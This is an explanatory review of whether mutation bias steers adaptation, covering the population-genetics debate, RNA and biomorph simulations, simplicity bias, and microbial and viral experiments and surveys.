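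The decline also depends on the number of possible mutations being limited. In a finite gene, a high mutation supply removes the bias by making every useful mutation available. The 2023 review considers an idealized model with infinitely many sites, where this never happens. More common kinds of mutation continue to provide more of the candidates, so the bias remains influential at any mutation supply.

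Cano and colleagues cite Gomez, Bertram and Masel (2020) in support of arrival bias, but Gomez and colleagues studied a slightly different question about clonal interference. They modelled two traits improving at the same time in an asexual population. One trait had a higher rate of beneficial mutations (U), and the other had beneficial mutations with a larger advantage (s). The trait that would have improved faster on its own dominated adaptation, while the other largely stalled.

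In the origin-fixation regime, beneficial mutations arise at rate NU, each has a 2s chance of fixing, and each that fixes adds s to fitness, so the speed of improvement is proportional to U·s². The selection coefficient is squared here, unlike in B/K, because it affects both how often mutations fix and how much they add. A trait with half the advantage therefore needs four times the mutation rate to improve at the same speed.

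When many beneficial mutations compete (clonal interference), mutation bias must be much larger to direct adaptation. Gomez and colleagues found that differences in the beneficial mutation rate (U) must then be at least ten to twelve times as large as differences in selective advantage (s), and they judged that some published claims of mutation-biased adaptation met this standard. But when U is larger than s, the speed of adaptation is only twice as sensitive to s as to U, as it is when mutations don't compete, even though clonal interference is pervasive. So clonal interference doesn't rule out mutation-biased adaptation, contrary to what some critics had supposed, but over a wide range of conditions the bias must be very large.

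*Mutation-biased adaptation is consequential even in large bacterial populations* reports simulations and experiments with two strains of *E. coli* that have high mutation rates and different mutation biases. The influence of mutation bias did not necessarily weaken in large populations and could grow stronger, depending above all on how closely the bias aligned with selection. In the beetle example, competition hurts the common mutation because it is the worse one, but a common mutation that is also one of the best is much less likely to be outcompeted.

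### From a single step to a trend

The calculations so far concern one step, in which one useful variant spreads. Stoltzfus illustrates what happens over many steps with a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches out with a limb and finds a hold. It tends to move to the hold if it is higher, so it climbs. If its left limbs are longer or more active, it finds more holds on the left, so it moves left as it climbs. On a smooth dome it spirals but still reaches the summit. On a rugged mountain it tends to get stuck on a local peak above and to the left of where it started.

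A simulation that Stoltzfus published in 2006 behaved the same way. It followed a gene whose protein improved step by step, with a mutation bias toward the DNA letters G and C. The protein's fitness depended on interactions among its amino acids, which could be adjusted to make the fitness landscape smoother or rougher. On a perfectly smooth landscape, the bias changed the route but not the final protein. On a rough one, the protein became richer in amino acids whose codons contain many Gs and Cs, such as glycine and alanine, even though every step was beneficial. Biases no larger than those estimated for real genomes produced differences in amino acid composition about as large as those among real proteins.

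Biologists had usually attributed such differences to mutation acting without selection. Given the simulation, a match between mutation bias and protein composition is no longer evidence that selection was absent, though biologists may still have been right about particular proteins.

Mutation bias can also affect how easily a population finds a fitness peak. The 2023 review describes simulations of evolution in the short DNA sequences that gene-regulating proteins bind. Populations climbed most easily when their mutation bias matched the kinds of change that led uphill. Their exact route then became harder to predict, because more of the upward routes consisted of likely mutations.

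### Are the conditions too restrictive?

Svensson and Berger argued in 2019 that mutation bias matters to adaptation only under restrictive conditions, and Svensson repeated the argument in 2022. In their reply to the 2022 article, Cano and colleagues list six conditions that they consider unnecessary for mutation bias to matter: small populations, weak selection, high mutation rates, a strict origin-fixation regime, drift, and a particular kind of interaction between mutations.

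Arrival bias requires neither weak selection nor a high mutation rate. Stoltzfus made selection 200 times stronger without changing the odds, and a higher mutation rate weakens the bias. Mutation pressure does require these conditions, because the mutation rate u must be comparable to the selection coefficient s. The β results also show that arrival bias doesn't need strict origin-fixation conditions, although it does need a limited mutation supply.

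Arrival bias does not require drift or a small population, although population size still matters. Cano and colleagues point out that it concerns beneficial variants, so no harmful variant has to spread. The supposed requirement comes from remarks by Michael Lynch, which Svensson cited, about Bulmer's model of codon usage. That model does require a small population, because slightly harmful codons reach fixation in it by chance.

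At a given mutation rate, a population a thousand times larger produces a thousand times as many mutations per generation, so it is far more likely to contain several useful ones at once. Sceptics are right that large populations can weaken arrival bias, but this happens because useful mutations compete with each other, not because drift is lacking.

The sixth condition, reciprocal sign epistasis, means that two mutations each help when alone but harm in combination. A beetle with both the dark and the green mutation might be a muddy colour that is visible against any background. Cano and colleagues reply that models of a single step don't need to assume anything about combinations, and that their own simulations added up the effects of mutations. This answers the objection, at least for the next step.

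This does not fully answer the objection for the longer term. If dark and green work well together, a population that becomes dark first can acquire green later, and the bias has affected only the order. The 2023 review acknowledges that on a fixed, finite landscape where mutations do not interact, a bias changes the order and number of steps but not the final result. The bias leaves a lasting difference only if the first change makes the second less useful or unavailable. The sceptics were right to raise this requirement, though meeting it does not take unusual circumstances. For example, two mutations that put different amino acids at the same position in a protein exclude each other.

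### How often do populations wait for new mutations?

A much harder objection to answer is Svensson's argument that natural populations usually contain abundant genetic variation, so selection seldom depends on new mutations. The biologists who built the modern theory of evolution held the same view, which they supported with an experiment by William Castle. By selective breeding, Castle turned mottled rats almost entirely black or almost entirely white in fewer than 20 generations, too few for new mutations to have mattered much. Theodosius Dobzhansky and colleagues wrote in a 1977 textbook that even a tenfold rise in mutation rates would add only a very small fraction to the variation already present.

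Cano and colleagues call the classical reasoning "safe" where evolution only shifts the frequencies of existing variants. But they argue that evolution often depends on new mutations, and they cite cases from viruses, bacteria, animals and plants in which adaptive changes follow mutation rates.

They also argue that Svensson is inconsistent. Svensson accepts that two populations in identical environments can diverge because different useful mutations happen to arise first in each, a process called mutation-order speciation when it produces new species. But if the order of arrival can affect evolution when it is due to chance, it can also do so when one mutation is predictably more likely to come first. This seems right, in the sense that no population-genetic condition allows chance to influence which mutation arrives first but prevents mutation bias from doing so.

 

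The argument shows that arrival bias can occur wherever mutation-order effects can, but not that either is common. Abundant variation does not settle that question in the sceptics' favour, because their buffet view requires that the particular helpful variants already be present. A population may vary at thousands of genes and still lack the one change that makes an enzyme resist a new poison. Helpful variants are much more likely to be present already for a trait such as body size, which many genes affect slightly.

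The best measurements of β come from populations whose conditions favour arrival bias. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the yeast and two bacteria in their data had little or no recombination and little initial genetic variation, and they leave open whether mutation bias matters as much in sexual populations. On present theory, confidence in arrival bias should be high for microbes adapting by single mutations of large effect, and considerably lower for animals and plants adapting through many mutations of small effect.

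### Does standard theory already cover it?

Svensson and Berger regard any influence mutation bias has as entirely consistent with standard evolutionary theory. Stoltzfus reports that one eminent theorist thought the 2001 result was not worth explaining because professionals all believe in mutation, selection and drift. Lynch cited the result in 2007 alongside sources going back to Darwin, and remarked that the idea of mutation pressure as a driving force was not new.

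The ideas behind this theory were old. Haldane published the 2s approximation in 1927. Stoltzfus quotes a 1936 book in which the geneticist A. F. Shull wrote that an allele produced twice by mutation has twice as good a chance of surviving as one produced once. Models that multiply a rate of origin by a probability of fixation date from 1969. In 1971 Jack King argued that serine, which has six codons, should become fixed about six times as often as methionine, which has one, even when both would improve a protein.

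Yet for decades leading biologists drew the opposite conclusion. Cano and colleagues complain that Svensson describes the Haldane-Fisher argument as the claim that most mutations are harmful and selection opposes them, then reports that later research has largely upheld it. That version leaves out the disputed inference that tendencies in mutation cannot direct evolution. In 1985 John Maynard Smith and colleagues noted that biologists still generally accepted this inference, and wrote that it "deserves reexamination". According to Stoltzfus, nobody re-examined it until 2001. As recently as 2026, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* contrasted the traditional argument that selection dominates mutation bias, except under neutrality, with recent work showing that the bias can influence adaptation.

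Whether arrival bias is consistent with standard theory depends on what "standard theory" means, though the odds are B/K either way. Arrival bias follows from the equations of population genetics and requires no revision of them, but it contradicts a prominent part of what biologists taught about the causes of direction in evolution.

### "Force", "alone" and "overpower"

Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. *Climbing Mount Probable* describes classical evolutionary theory as a theory of forces, in which each cause shifts gene frequencies in a population and mutation is a weak force that selection easily opposes. This description works well for variants that already exist. For example, selection, drift or mutation could in principle raise a variant from 500 to 506 copies in a population of 1,000.

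Going from no copies to six is arithmetically the same change, but selection and drift cannot begin it, because only mutation can produce the first copy. Stoltzfus adds that a stronger force should have a larger effect, but in the simulations strengthening selection left the odds unchanged, and weakening mutation did not reduce mutation's influence. "Force" is therefore a poor word for arrival bias, though it is reasonable for mutation pressure, which opposes selection and can be compared with it in strength.

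The word "cause" is easier to defend. If an experimenter changes B and holds everything else fixed, the outcomes change in a predictable way, which is what scientists ordinarily mean by a cause. We can also compare the contributions of mutation and selection, because the logarithm of the odds is log B minus log K. In the beetle example, a sixteenfold mutation bias outweighs a twofold difference in advantage. At the buffet, changing B does not affect the outcome, so mutation bias is not a cause of it.

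Svensson also wrote that mutation bias is "unlikely to overpower selection". Cano and colleagues consider this a conceptual error, since selection can act only on variants that exist: "Mutation samples from the possible, selection from the actual." When dark beetles spread through a population that has never contained a green one, selection has favoured dark over red, the only alternative. Mutation does overpower selection in Haldane's model when u exceeds s, but not in the beetle example.

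Svensson found no convincing evidence that directed mutations are important or that mutation rates "alone" strongly influence adaptation. Cano and colleagues object both to the word "alone" and to the pairing of these two claims. They suggest the pairing is like denying, in one sentence, that people communicate telepathically with aliens and that mutation bias affects adaptation.

Svensson is right that mutation rates alone cannot produce adaptation, since the formula N · u · 2s gives zero when the advantage s is zero. But it also gives zero when the mutation rate u is zero, so selection alone cannot produce adaptation from new mutations either, and few biologists would therefore doubt that selection influences adaptation.

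## Computer studies of the "arrival of the frequent"

The idea that selection cannot spread a variant until mutation has produced it is older than population genetics. In 1887 the philosopher Jacob Gould Schurman wrote that the survival of the fittest "does not explain the arrival of the fittest". According to *Whence “Arrival of the Fittest”?*, a history of the phrase from the American science-education organisation NCSE, the botanist J. Arthur Harris quoted the line from memory in a 1904 review of a book by Hugo de Vries. De Vries, who argued that new species originate by mutation, then ended a book of his own with it, and later writers often credit him with it. Schurman and de Vries used the phrase to point out that Darwin's theory explained why useful variants spread but not where they came from.

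*The Arrival of the Fittest* (Fontana and Buss, 1994) gave the phrase a broader meaning. Population genetics starts with genes, individuals and populations already in place, and Fontana and Buss wanted to know how such things come to exist. They simulated an abstract chemistry in which each molecule is a small mathematical function, and a collision applies one function to another to make a third. The simulation produced collections of functions that kept regenerating their own members and repaired themselves after disturbance, although the model included no natural selection.

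The biologist Andreas Wagner used the phrase "arrival of the fittest" as the title of a 2014 book about a narrower problem, how new traits originate. In an interview for World Science Festival's *Smart Reads*, Wagner compared evolution to a crowd of readers wandering through a library of every possible protein sequence. If only one sequence could keep a fish's blood from freezing, evolution could not find it in 40 billion years. But a great many sequences work, and they are scattered throughout the library. A population can therefore drift from one to another without losing the trait, and come across new traits on the way.

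Wagner's library helps explain why innovation is possible. It starts from the fact that many sequences can produce the same trait. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and colleagues use this fact to predict which innovations will occur. Some traits have far more sequences than others, so mutation should find those traits sooner.

### A bias without unequal mutation rates

A genotype-phenotype map specifies which trait each genetic sequence produces. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues point out in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) that the trait can be anything from the folded structure of a molecule to the layout of a body. Suppose that a sequence of 12 letters determines a beetle's colour, with four possible letters at each position. Dark needs particular letters at four positions and leaves eight free, so 4⁸ or 65,536 sequences produce it. Green needs particular letters at ten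 positions and leaves two free, so only 16 sequences produce it. A random sequence is therefore 4,096 times as likely to give dark as green, even if every letter change is equally likely.

The best-studied real example is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. A strand of RNA folds back on itself as its letters pair up, and the pattern of pairs, called its secondary structure, strongly affects what the molecule can do. A computer can predict this pattern from the sequence. There are about 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of length 20, and they fold into only 11,219 structures. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) report in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* that the most common structure has about ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest. At length 100 the estimated difference is more than 50 orders of magnitude, whereas the excess of transitions in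 *E. coli* is only about twofold.

Researchers can make such counts only for fairly simple maps, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. In *From genotypes to organisms*, Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues (2020) consider it an open question whether the properties of these maps can predict the traits of whole organisms.

### How long a population waits for a trait

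In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated populations of RNA sequences whose fitness depends only on the structures they fold into. Every letter has the same small probability of changing to any of the other three. To measure waiting times, they let the population drift among sequences that fold into a single structure and recorded when each of the other structures first appeared.

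In a population of N individuals with L letters each, and a mutation rate of μ per letter, N·L·μ mutations occur per generation. Let φ (phi) be the share of these mutations that produce a particular new structure. The expected number of individuals with that structure is then N·L·μ·φ per generation, and the probability that none has appeared after T generations is about exp(−N·L·μ·φ·T). Setting this to one half gives the median discovery time:

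T = 0.69/(N · L · μ · φ)

Schaper and Louis found that φ is roughly proportional to the structure's frequency, its share of all possible sequences, so discovery time is roughly inversely proportional to frequency. A population of 100,000 individuals with 20 letters each and a mutation rate of one in 100,000 per letter has 20 mutations per generation. The median wait for a structure is then between three and four generations if one mutation in a hundred produces it, about 35,000 if one in a million does, and about 350 million if one in ten billion does.

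The formula assumes that the population is spread over many sequences. When mutations are so rare that nearly all individuals share one sequence, extra individuals mostly repeat the same few mutations until drift carries the population to a new sequence. A larger population then does little to speed up discovery. The time to find a structure is still inversely proportional to φ, because a rare structure is one mutation away from fewer of the sequences that the population passes through.

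Schaper and Louis started one population of length-20 sequences on the third most common structure. The quickest discoveries took about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the structures that a single mutation could have produced had not appeared, and they estimated that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations. Frequency predicted discovery only roughly. Discovery times differed by a factor of about ten between structures with nearly the same φ, and some fairly common structures were not one mutation away from any sequence in the starting network. These errors are large for predicting a single structure, but small compared with the range of discovery times, which spans ten orders of magnitude.

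The formula does not depend on how useful the new structure would be. If the environment changes again before a structure appears, that structure's advantage never has any effect.

### A common structure against a fitter one

Schaper and Louis then let two useful structures compete, using RNA of length 12 and a population of 1,000. About 6.7% of mutations from the starting structure produced the common one and 0.15% produced the rare one, a 45-fold difference. No single mutation led from one useful structure to the other. The common structure had an advantage of 0.002, and they varied the rare one's advantage from 0.002 upward. By the B/K rule, the rare structure would need 45 times the common one's advantage to have an even chance.

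In these runs the common structure was much more likely to reach fixation, even when the rare one was much fitter. Raising the mutation rate made the rare structure more likely to appear at some point, but the common one still appeared much earlier and more often. Schaper and Louis called this the "arrival of the frequent".

They distinguish the arrival of the frequent from the survival of the flattest, in which two types compete at a high mutation rate and the type with more sequences wins because fewer of its offspring lose the trait. The survival of the flattest also appeared in their runs at high mutation rates, when the rare structure's advantage was not too large. But it requires both types to be present, whereas the arrival of the frequent can occur when the fitter type has never existed.

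Population size (1,000) times the selective advantage (0.002) was only 2 in these runs, so chance was still important. The common form might not still win under stronger selection.

### Dawkins's biomorphs

In *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) tested stronger selection in biomorphs, the model from *The Blind Watchmaker* that Richard Dawkins made famous as a demonstration of what selection can do. A biomorph is a branching line drawing that a computer generates from nine whole numbers, which serve as its genes. Eight set the direction and length of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of growth stages. A mutation raises or lowers one number by one.

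Martin and colleagues allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight for the ninth, which gives 7⁸ × 8 or 46,118,408 genotypes, and drew every one. They counted two drawings as the same form if they matched on a 30 by 30 grid, which left about 9.8 million forms. About nine million of these forms came from only two genotypes each, while some came from around 100,000. More than 1% of all genotypes produced a plain vertical line.

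In a simulated population of 2,000 without selection, the most common of three tracked forms appeared in about seven individuals per generation, the next in one individual every 28 generations, and the rarest twice in 100,000 generations.

They then simulated a population of 500 that started with one form and could mutate to two fitter ones. Every other form was lethal. About 1% of mutations from the starting form produced the common fitter form, and about 0.02% produced the rare one, which was the fittest. The smallest advantage (s) they tested was 0.02, so population size times s was at least 10 and selection was strong compared with chance. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of advantages.

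The common form usually took over first across the whole range of advantages Martin and colleagues tested, from 0.02 upwards. The rare form was likely to take over once it appeared, but it seldom appeared before the common form had taken over. It did so slightly more often when the common form's advantage was only 0.02, because the common form then spread more slowly. The rare form's own advantage did not affect when it first appeared, and Martin and colleagues note that even infinite fitness would not have helped.

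This answers the question about strong selection only for one pair of forms in a small population. At the mutation rate Martin and colleagues used, the common form arises about once in 230 generations and the rare one about once in 12,000. In a population a thousand times larger, the rare form would arise about every 12 generations, and the two forms would often compete directly. Many other pairs would show no bias, because both forms have just two genotypes. Martin and colleagues estimate that most of the biomorphs Dawkins discussed are complex forms with few genotypes, so the bias would matter little in a choice among those.

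Selection can also reach a very rare form in stages. Dawkins bred an insect shape, failed to record its genes, and struggled to find it again. Martin and colleagues chose a similar beetle shape that has only four genotypes and lies 13 mutations from a dot. Random mutation alone would almost never produce it, but if every intermediate form is fitter than the last, selection preserves each step. Mutations that leave the drawing unchanged also help, because they reduce the number of different forms the population has to pass through.

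### Why the common forms are simple

The common biomorphs are all simple. A biomorph that stops growing after three stages never uses three of its genes, which can take any of 343 (7³) combinations without changing the drawing. Reversing left and right doubles the number of genotypes to 686. A biomorph that grows for five stages or more uses every gene and typically has only two genotypes. When Martin and colleagues fixed the number of stages, a smaller bias towards simple forms remained. A vertical line, for instance, can consist of overlapping lines of many different lengths.

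They explain the general pattern, which they call simplicity bias, by imagining a monkey typing at random. The monkey has practically no chance of typing "01" 500 times, because it must get 1,000 characters right. If it is typing a computer program, it needs only a 21-character instruction to produce the same output. Genes are more like the program than the output, because development turns them into an organism's form.

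The length of the shortest program that produces an output is called its Kolmogorov complexity. For a broad class of maps, theory sets an upper limit on the probability P that a random input gives a particular output:

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

Here K is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b are constants for the map. Each added unit of complexity lowers the upper limit by the same factor. Complex forms therefore cannot be common, though simple forms can still be rare, and the biomorphs fit this pattern.

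Simplicity bias does not mean that evolution must make organisms simpler. There are many more complex forms than simple ones, so mutation may often produce some complex form even though each particular one is very unlikely. Selection may also favour complexity.

### Natural RNA still had to work

Dingle and colleagues looked for the same bias in nature. They folded between one and five million random RNA sequences at each of six lengths from 40 to 126 nucleotides, and compared them with natural RNAs from a large database. The natural RNAs were non-coding, meaning they do a job in the cell themselves instead of carrying instructions for a protein. The team grouped the structures into broader shapes because tiny differences in pairing rarely affect what an RNA does.

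The random sequences produced 224 of the 225 natural shapes. At length 126 there are about a trillion possible shapes. The database contained 68 of them, and Martin and colleagues report that all 68 are among the 96 most frequent. A shape's frequency in nature also correlated closely with its frequency among random sequences (0.86 to 0.95).

Dingle and colleagues accept that selection has acted on natural RNAs, since cells depend on them and a random sequence would seldom do the same job. But they argue that selection could act only on the shapes that had appeared, nearly all of which were common ones. Once a shape was good enough, selection refined the sequence and mostly left the shape alone. They therefore attribute a molecule's function to selection, but use the bias to explain why it has that shape and not another that could have worked as well. They also point to laboratory experiments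 in which researchers select working molecules from pools of random RNA and repeatedly obtain the same structures.

The reply is convincing for the shapes that are missing from nature, because selection cannot have rejected a trillion shapes that never arose. It is less convincing for the relative numbers of the shapes that did arise. Common shapes also withstand mutation better, which Dingle and colleagues acknowledge may be useful. The database is also uneven, with a surplus of the transfer RNA shape that they attribute to researchers' special interest in it.

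Dingle and colleagues suggest that the close match makes it more plausible that the much smaller biases in DNA mutation affect adaptation. The match is weak evidence for this, because the frequencies they compared span four or five orders of magnitude, and a twofold difference would hardly be visible on that scale.

### Functions that neural networks learn

Louis's group has applied the argument to neural networks, in which adjustable numbers called parameters determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The parameters correspond to the genotype and the resulting function to the trait, and vastly more parameter settings produce some functions than others. Dingle and colleagues describe a study by Mingard and colleagues, who estimated how likely ordinary training was to arrive at each function. This probability was close to that of getting the same function by picking at random from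 the parameter settings that fit the training data. The study concerns which of many possible functions a network learns from a given set of data, not whether further training makes a model more or less willing to help with harmful requests.

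## Experiments and surveys of adaptation in living organisms

The most direct way to test whether mutation bias affects adaptation in living organisms is to change the bias and see whether populations adapt differently.

### Experiments that change the mutations

Cells have enzymes that repair damaged or miscopied DNA. A bacterium that loses one becomes a mutator. Its mutation rate rises, and its mutation bias changes because each enzyme prevents particular kinds of error. In a 2015 experiment, which Cano and colleagues describe in their 2023 review, Couce and colleagues exposed 192 lines of *E. coli* to increasing concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some lines came from a normal parent, and others came from a mutator with either a defective *mutH* gene, which produces mostly transitions, or a defective *mutT* gene, which produces mostly A-to-C transversions.

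Most of the resistance mutations were in a single gene, *ftsI*. Lines from the *mutH* parent tended to become resistant through a small set of transitions, and lines from the *mutT* parent through a small set of A-to-C transversions. Both mutators mutate much faster than normal *E. coli*, but by similar amounts, so their higher mutation rates cannot explain this difference. In the strains that Sane and colleagues measured in 2025, losing *mutH* raised the mutation rate about 230-fold and losing *mutT* raised it about 250-fold.

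*Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* describes an older experiment in which researchers changed the mutation bias of the virus T7 by growing it with a chemical that favours mutations from G or C to A or T. In 11 cases the virus evolved a mutation that cut a protein short, and all 11 mutations were of the type the chemical favours.

Mutators are extreme, but they also occur outside the laboratory. They often evolve in disease-causing bacteria, including *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis (Horton and Taylor, 2023, *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*).

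In 2021 Horton and colleagues changed the mutation rate at one site without disabling any repair enzyme. They used two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could not swim because they lacked a working copy of the gene that switches on the flagellum, the tail that propels the cell. On soft agar these bacteria run out of food, so any mutant that can swim has a large advantage. Within days, mutations restored swimming by overactivating a protein that normally controls nitrogen use. The overactive protein partly took over the missing gene's function.

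In one strain, the same mutation, a change from A to C at position 289 of the gene *ntrB*, accounted for more than 95% of the cases in which swimming was restored. In the other strain, mutations in several genes restored swimming. The researchers suspected that silent DNA differences, which do not affect the protein, made position 289 a mutational hotspot in the first strain. Using only silent changes, they removed the hotspot from the first strain and built it into the second. The *ntrB* mutation then became the usual way to regain swimming in the second strain and was no longer the usual way in the first.

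Flanagan, Horton and Taylor (2023), in *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, found no significant difference in growth between bacteria with and without the six silent changes that create the hotspot. Silent changes can sometimes affect growth, so selection might otherwise have explained the result. With no significant difference in growth, the mutation rate seems to be the only plausible cause of the different outcome.

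Flanagan and colleagues then tested whether the hotspot leads to the best available mutation. It nearly did on a rich medium, since only two of the alternative mutations that evolved there made the bacteria swim faster than the hotspot mutation did. On a minimal medium, with ammonium as the only nitrogen source, 13 of the 16 mutants that evolved without the hotspot swam faster than the hotspot mutant.

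Yet bacteria with the hotspot usually won when the two non-swimming strains shared a plate of minimal medium and had to wait for a mutation. They swam first on 11 of 12 plates, and on the twelfth both strains began to swim at the same time. When the researchers instead started with equal numbers of the hotspot mutant and the fastest alternative mutant, both already able to swim, the alternative swam faster and consistently ended ahead on the same medium. Within a single species, the first experiment matches Stoltzfus's sushi conveyor and the second matches his buffet.

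### Reversing a long-standing bias

A mutation bias may also affect which useful mutations remain available. A population biased toward transitions produces them more often than transversions, so it should gradually use up more of the useful transitions. If the bias then reverses, the population produces more of the previously rare transversions, and a larger share of these should be useful.

In *Shifts in mutation spectra enhance access to beneficial mutations* (2023), Sane, Diwan and colleagues found this effect in simulations and then looked for it in *E. coli*. They deleted a repair gene, *mutY*, to make a mutator strain in which most mutations were transversions. They let mutations accumulate with almost no selection until they had 80 normal and 79 mutator strains with one new mutation each, then measured how fast each strain grew in 16 environments. On average, 36% of the mutator's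 mutations improved growth, compared with 28% of the normal strain's. To check whether the missing gene itself made mutations look more beneficial, they put the same 19 mutations into both kinds of bacteria. Their effects were similar in both in every environment but one.

In 2025 Sane and colleagues extended the experiment to six mutator strains, whose mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, and measured the effects of about 100 mutations in each. The share of beneficial mutations was roughly 2.5 to 12 times as large in the strains that mostly produced transversions as in those with a stronger transition bias than normal.

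The results only partly fit the explanation. The earlier simulations predicted that reversing the bias between G or C and A or T would also help, but it made no difference. Sane and colleagues speculate that bacteria have reversed this bias more often in their history, so they have not used up one kind of mutation more than the other. Three strains with almost the same transition bias also had quite different shares of beneficial mutations when grown on glucose, for unknown reasons.

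These *E. coli* experiments measured the growth of single mutants and did not let populations adapt. They are therefore only indirect evidence for the prediction that a change in mutation bias can redirect adaptation, although *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats them as direct support. The antibiotic and swimming experiments are better evidence for that prediction. The *E. coli* measurements do give a reason to expect the influence of a bias to change over time, because a population that has used up its common useful mutations may depend more on rare ones.

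### Mutation rates compared with fitness

Most populations have neither a broken repair enzyme nor a strong mutation hotspot at a site where a mutation would help. Researchers test whether ordinary differences in mutation rates affect adaptation by comparing how often each useful mutation arises, how much it helps and how often it spreads.

In 2010, MacLean and colleagues studied resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Cano and colleagues report that the experiment included 284 cultures, in which 35 different resistance mutations appeared in one gene. The selection coefficients of these mutations were very large, from 0.3 to 0.9, so their chances of fixation should have differed by less than a factor of two. The researchers measured the mutation rates for 11 of the mutations and found that they differed 30-fold.

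A mutation's frequency among the resistant cultures increased roughly in proportion to its mutation rate. The two most frequent mutations were in the middle of the fitness range. The 11 mutation rates were uncorrelated with the selection coefficients, so greater usefulness does not explain why the common mutations succeeded.

Mutation is unusually likely to determine the outcome under rifampicin, because almost any resistance mutation is much better than none and the differences among them matter much less. If their advantages had also varied 30-fold, and had been small enough for the probability of fixation to be about 2s (twice the selective advantage), selection would have influenced the outcome as much as mutation did.

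In 2005, Rokyta and colleagues let 20 populations of φX174, a virus that infects bacteria, adapt by a single mutation each. The most common mutation spread through six of them but was the fourth fittest. A model with measured selection coefficients and unequal mutation rates predicted the outcomes better than one in which every mutation was equally likely.

In 2017 Sackman and colleagues repeated the procedure with three more viruses. In all four viruses, the mutation that won most often was not the fittest. This alone is fairly weak evidence of mutation bias, because when several mutations have similar advantages, chance will often make one of the less fit ones the most common in 20 trials. Stronger evidence is that 74 of the 80 winning mutations were transitions. If mutation had no bias and transitions were no more useful than transversions, we would expect about 27.

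Cells in the human body compete in a similar way. As people age, some lineages of blood cells acquire mutations, often in the gene *DNMT3A*, that help them outgrow the rest. According to the 2023 review by Cano and colleagues, the most common of these mutations replaces the amino acid arginine with histidine at position 882. Replacing it with cysteine would make the cells grow faster, but that mutation arises less often. Among mutations that make one type of leukaemia resistant to the drug imatinib, mutation rate also predicts how often each one causes resistance in patients better than fitness effect does.

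### Surveys of repeated adaptation

Stoltzfus and David McCandlish looked for the same effect more widely in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (2017), using published cases of amino acid changes that had evolved independently at least twice. They required evidence besides the repetition that each change was useful. For most of the natural cases, this evidence came from a separate experiment on the protein.

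Without any bias, the ratio of transitions to transversions should be about 0.5. Accounting for the genetic code and each species' codon usage gives ratios between 0.4 and 0.5. Stoltzfus and McCandlish used 0.5, the value in that range that makes an excess of transitions hardest to show.

The laboratory cases contained 304 transitions and 85 transversions. The natural cases, which included resistance to insecticides and herbicides, colour vision in vertebrates, and echolocation in mammals, contained 132 transitions and 99 transversions. The table compares these counts with others from this section.

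| Adaptive changes | Transitions | Transversions | Multiple of the expected 1:2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated changes, laboratory | 304 | 85 | 7.2 |
| Single-step adaptation in four viruses | 74 | 6 | 25 |
| Repeated changes, nature | 132 | 99 | 2.7 |
| Repeated changes, nature, without HIV | 91 | 95 | 1.9 |
| Drug resistance in tuberculosis, first data set | 1,755 | 1,020 | 3.4 |
| Drug resistance in tuberculosis, second data set | 1,771 | 900 | 3.9 |

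The excess of transitions among new mutations is usually two- to fivefold, so the natural and tuberculosis results are about the size that mutation bias would produce. The laboratory results are larger, partly because a successful mutation is counted each time it arises, and two of the laboratory transitions each arose 35 times. Counting each distinct change once lowers the laboratory ratio to 43:20, or 4.3 times the expected ratio.

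The natural ratio also depends heavily on a few cases. HIV's adaptation to the drug ritonavir accounts for 41 of the 132 transitions. Without it, the excess falls from 2.7-fold to 1.9-fold. Counting each natural change once gives 28 transitions and 27 transversions, about twice the expected ratio. The evidence for a bias in nature is therefore reasonably good, but the size of the bias is uncertain.

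Transitions are not the majority in every case. Monarch butterflies and several other insects feed on milkweed or related plants, which contain toxins that block the sodium pump, a protein that moves sodium out of cells. The survey includes 11 transversions and only two transitions among the repeated changes that made these insects' pumps resistant. In mammals, lizards and snakes that eat toxic plants, insects or toads, similar toxins have led to ten transitions and four transversions. When only a few changes can block a toxin, a twofold or threefold mutation bias may not be enough to make transitions the majority.

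The tuberculosis counts come from Payne and colleagues, who examined two collections of resistance mutations from patients. Tuberculosis bacteria suit this kind of study because they become resistant only through mutations in their own chromosome, whereas many other species can also acquire resistance genes from other bacteria.

Storz and colleagues looked for a different bias in birds. In birds and mammals, a C followed by a G (a CpG site) mutates unusually often, because cells attach a small chemical group to the C that affects DNA damage and repair. They compared haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, in 35 pairs of related bird populations, one from high altitude and one from low altitude. They found ten amino acid changes that probably helped birds cope with thin air. Six came from mutations at CpG sites, compared with about one expected by chance. Ten changes is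 a small sample, but the study is valuable because birds are sexual animals with far smaller populations than bacteria, and because it does not depend on transitions in general.

### How closely adaptation follows mutation rates

An excess of one type of mutation shows that a bias matters, but gives only a rough idea of how much. Cano and colleagues (2022) estimated β, which is 0 if mutation rates have no influence on adaptation and 1 if their influence is proportional. They used published adaptive changes in yeast, *E. coli* and tuberculosis bacteria, and took the mutation rates from separate studies. They also adjusted for how often each species uses each codon, since a common codon offers more sites where a given mutation can occur.

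The estimates of β were 1.05 for yeast, 0.98 for *E. coli* and 0.85 for tuberculosis. All three are close to 1, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude 0, but the interval for tuberculosis is wide (0.31 to 1.37).

Mutation rates can leave much of the outcome unexplained even when β is near 1. In the tuberculosis data, one transversion in the gene *katG*, which makes the bacteria resistant to the drug isoniazid, occurred 445 times, about a tenth of all the recorded changes. Transversions are the less common type of mutation in this species, so a general bias does not explain its success. The model used by Cano and colleagues also predicted the detailed pattern of changes much better in some species than in others. If one mutation arises twice as often as another, β measures how much this improves its odds on average, but the two may still differ greatly in usefulness.

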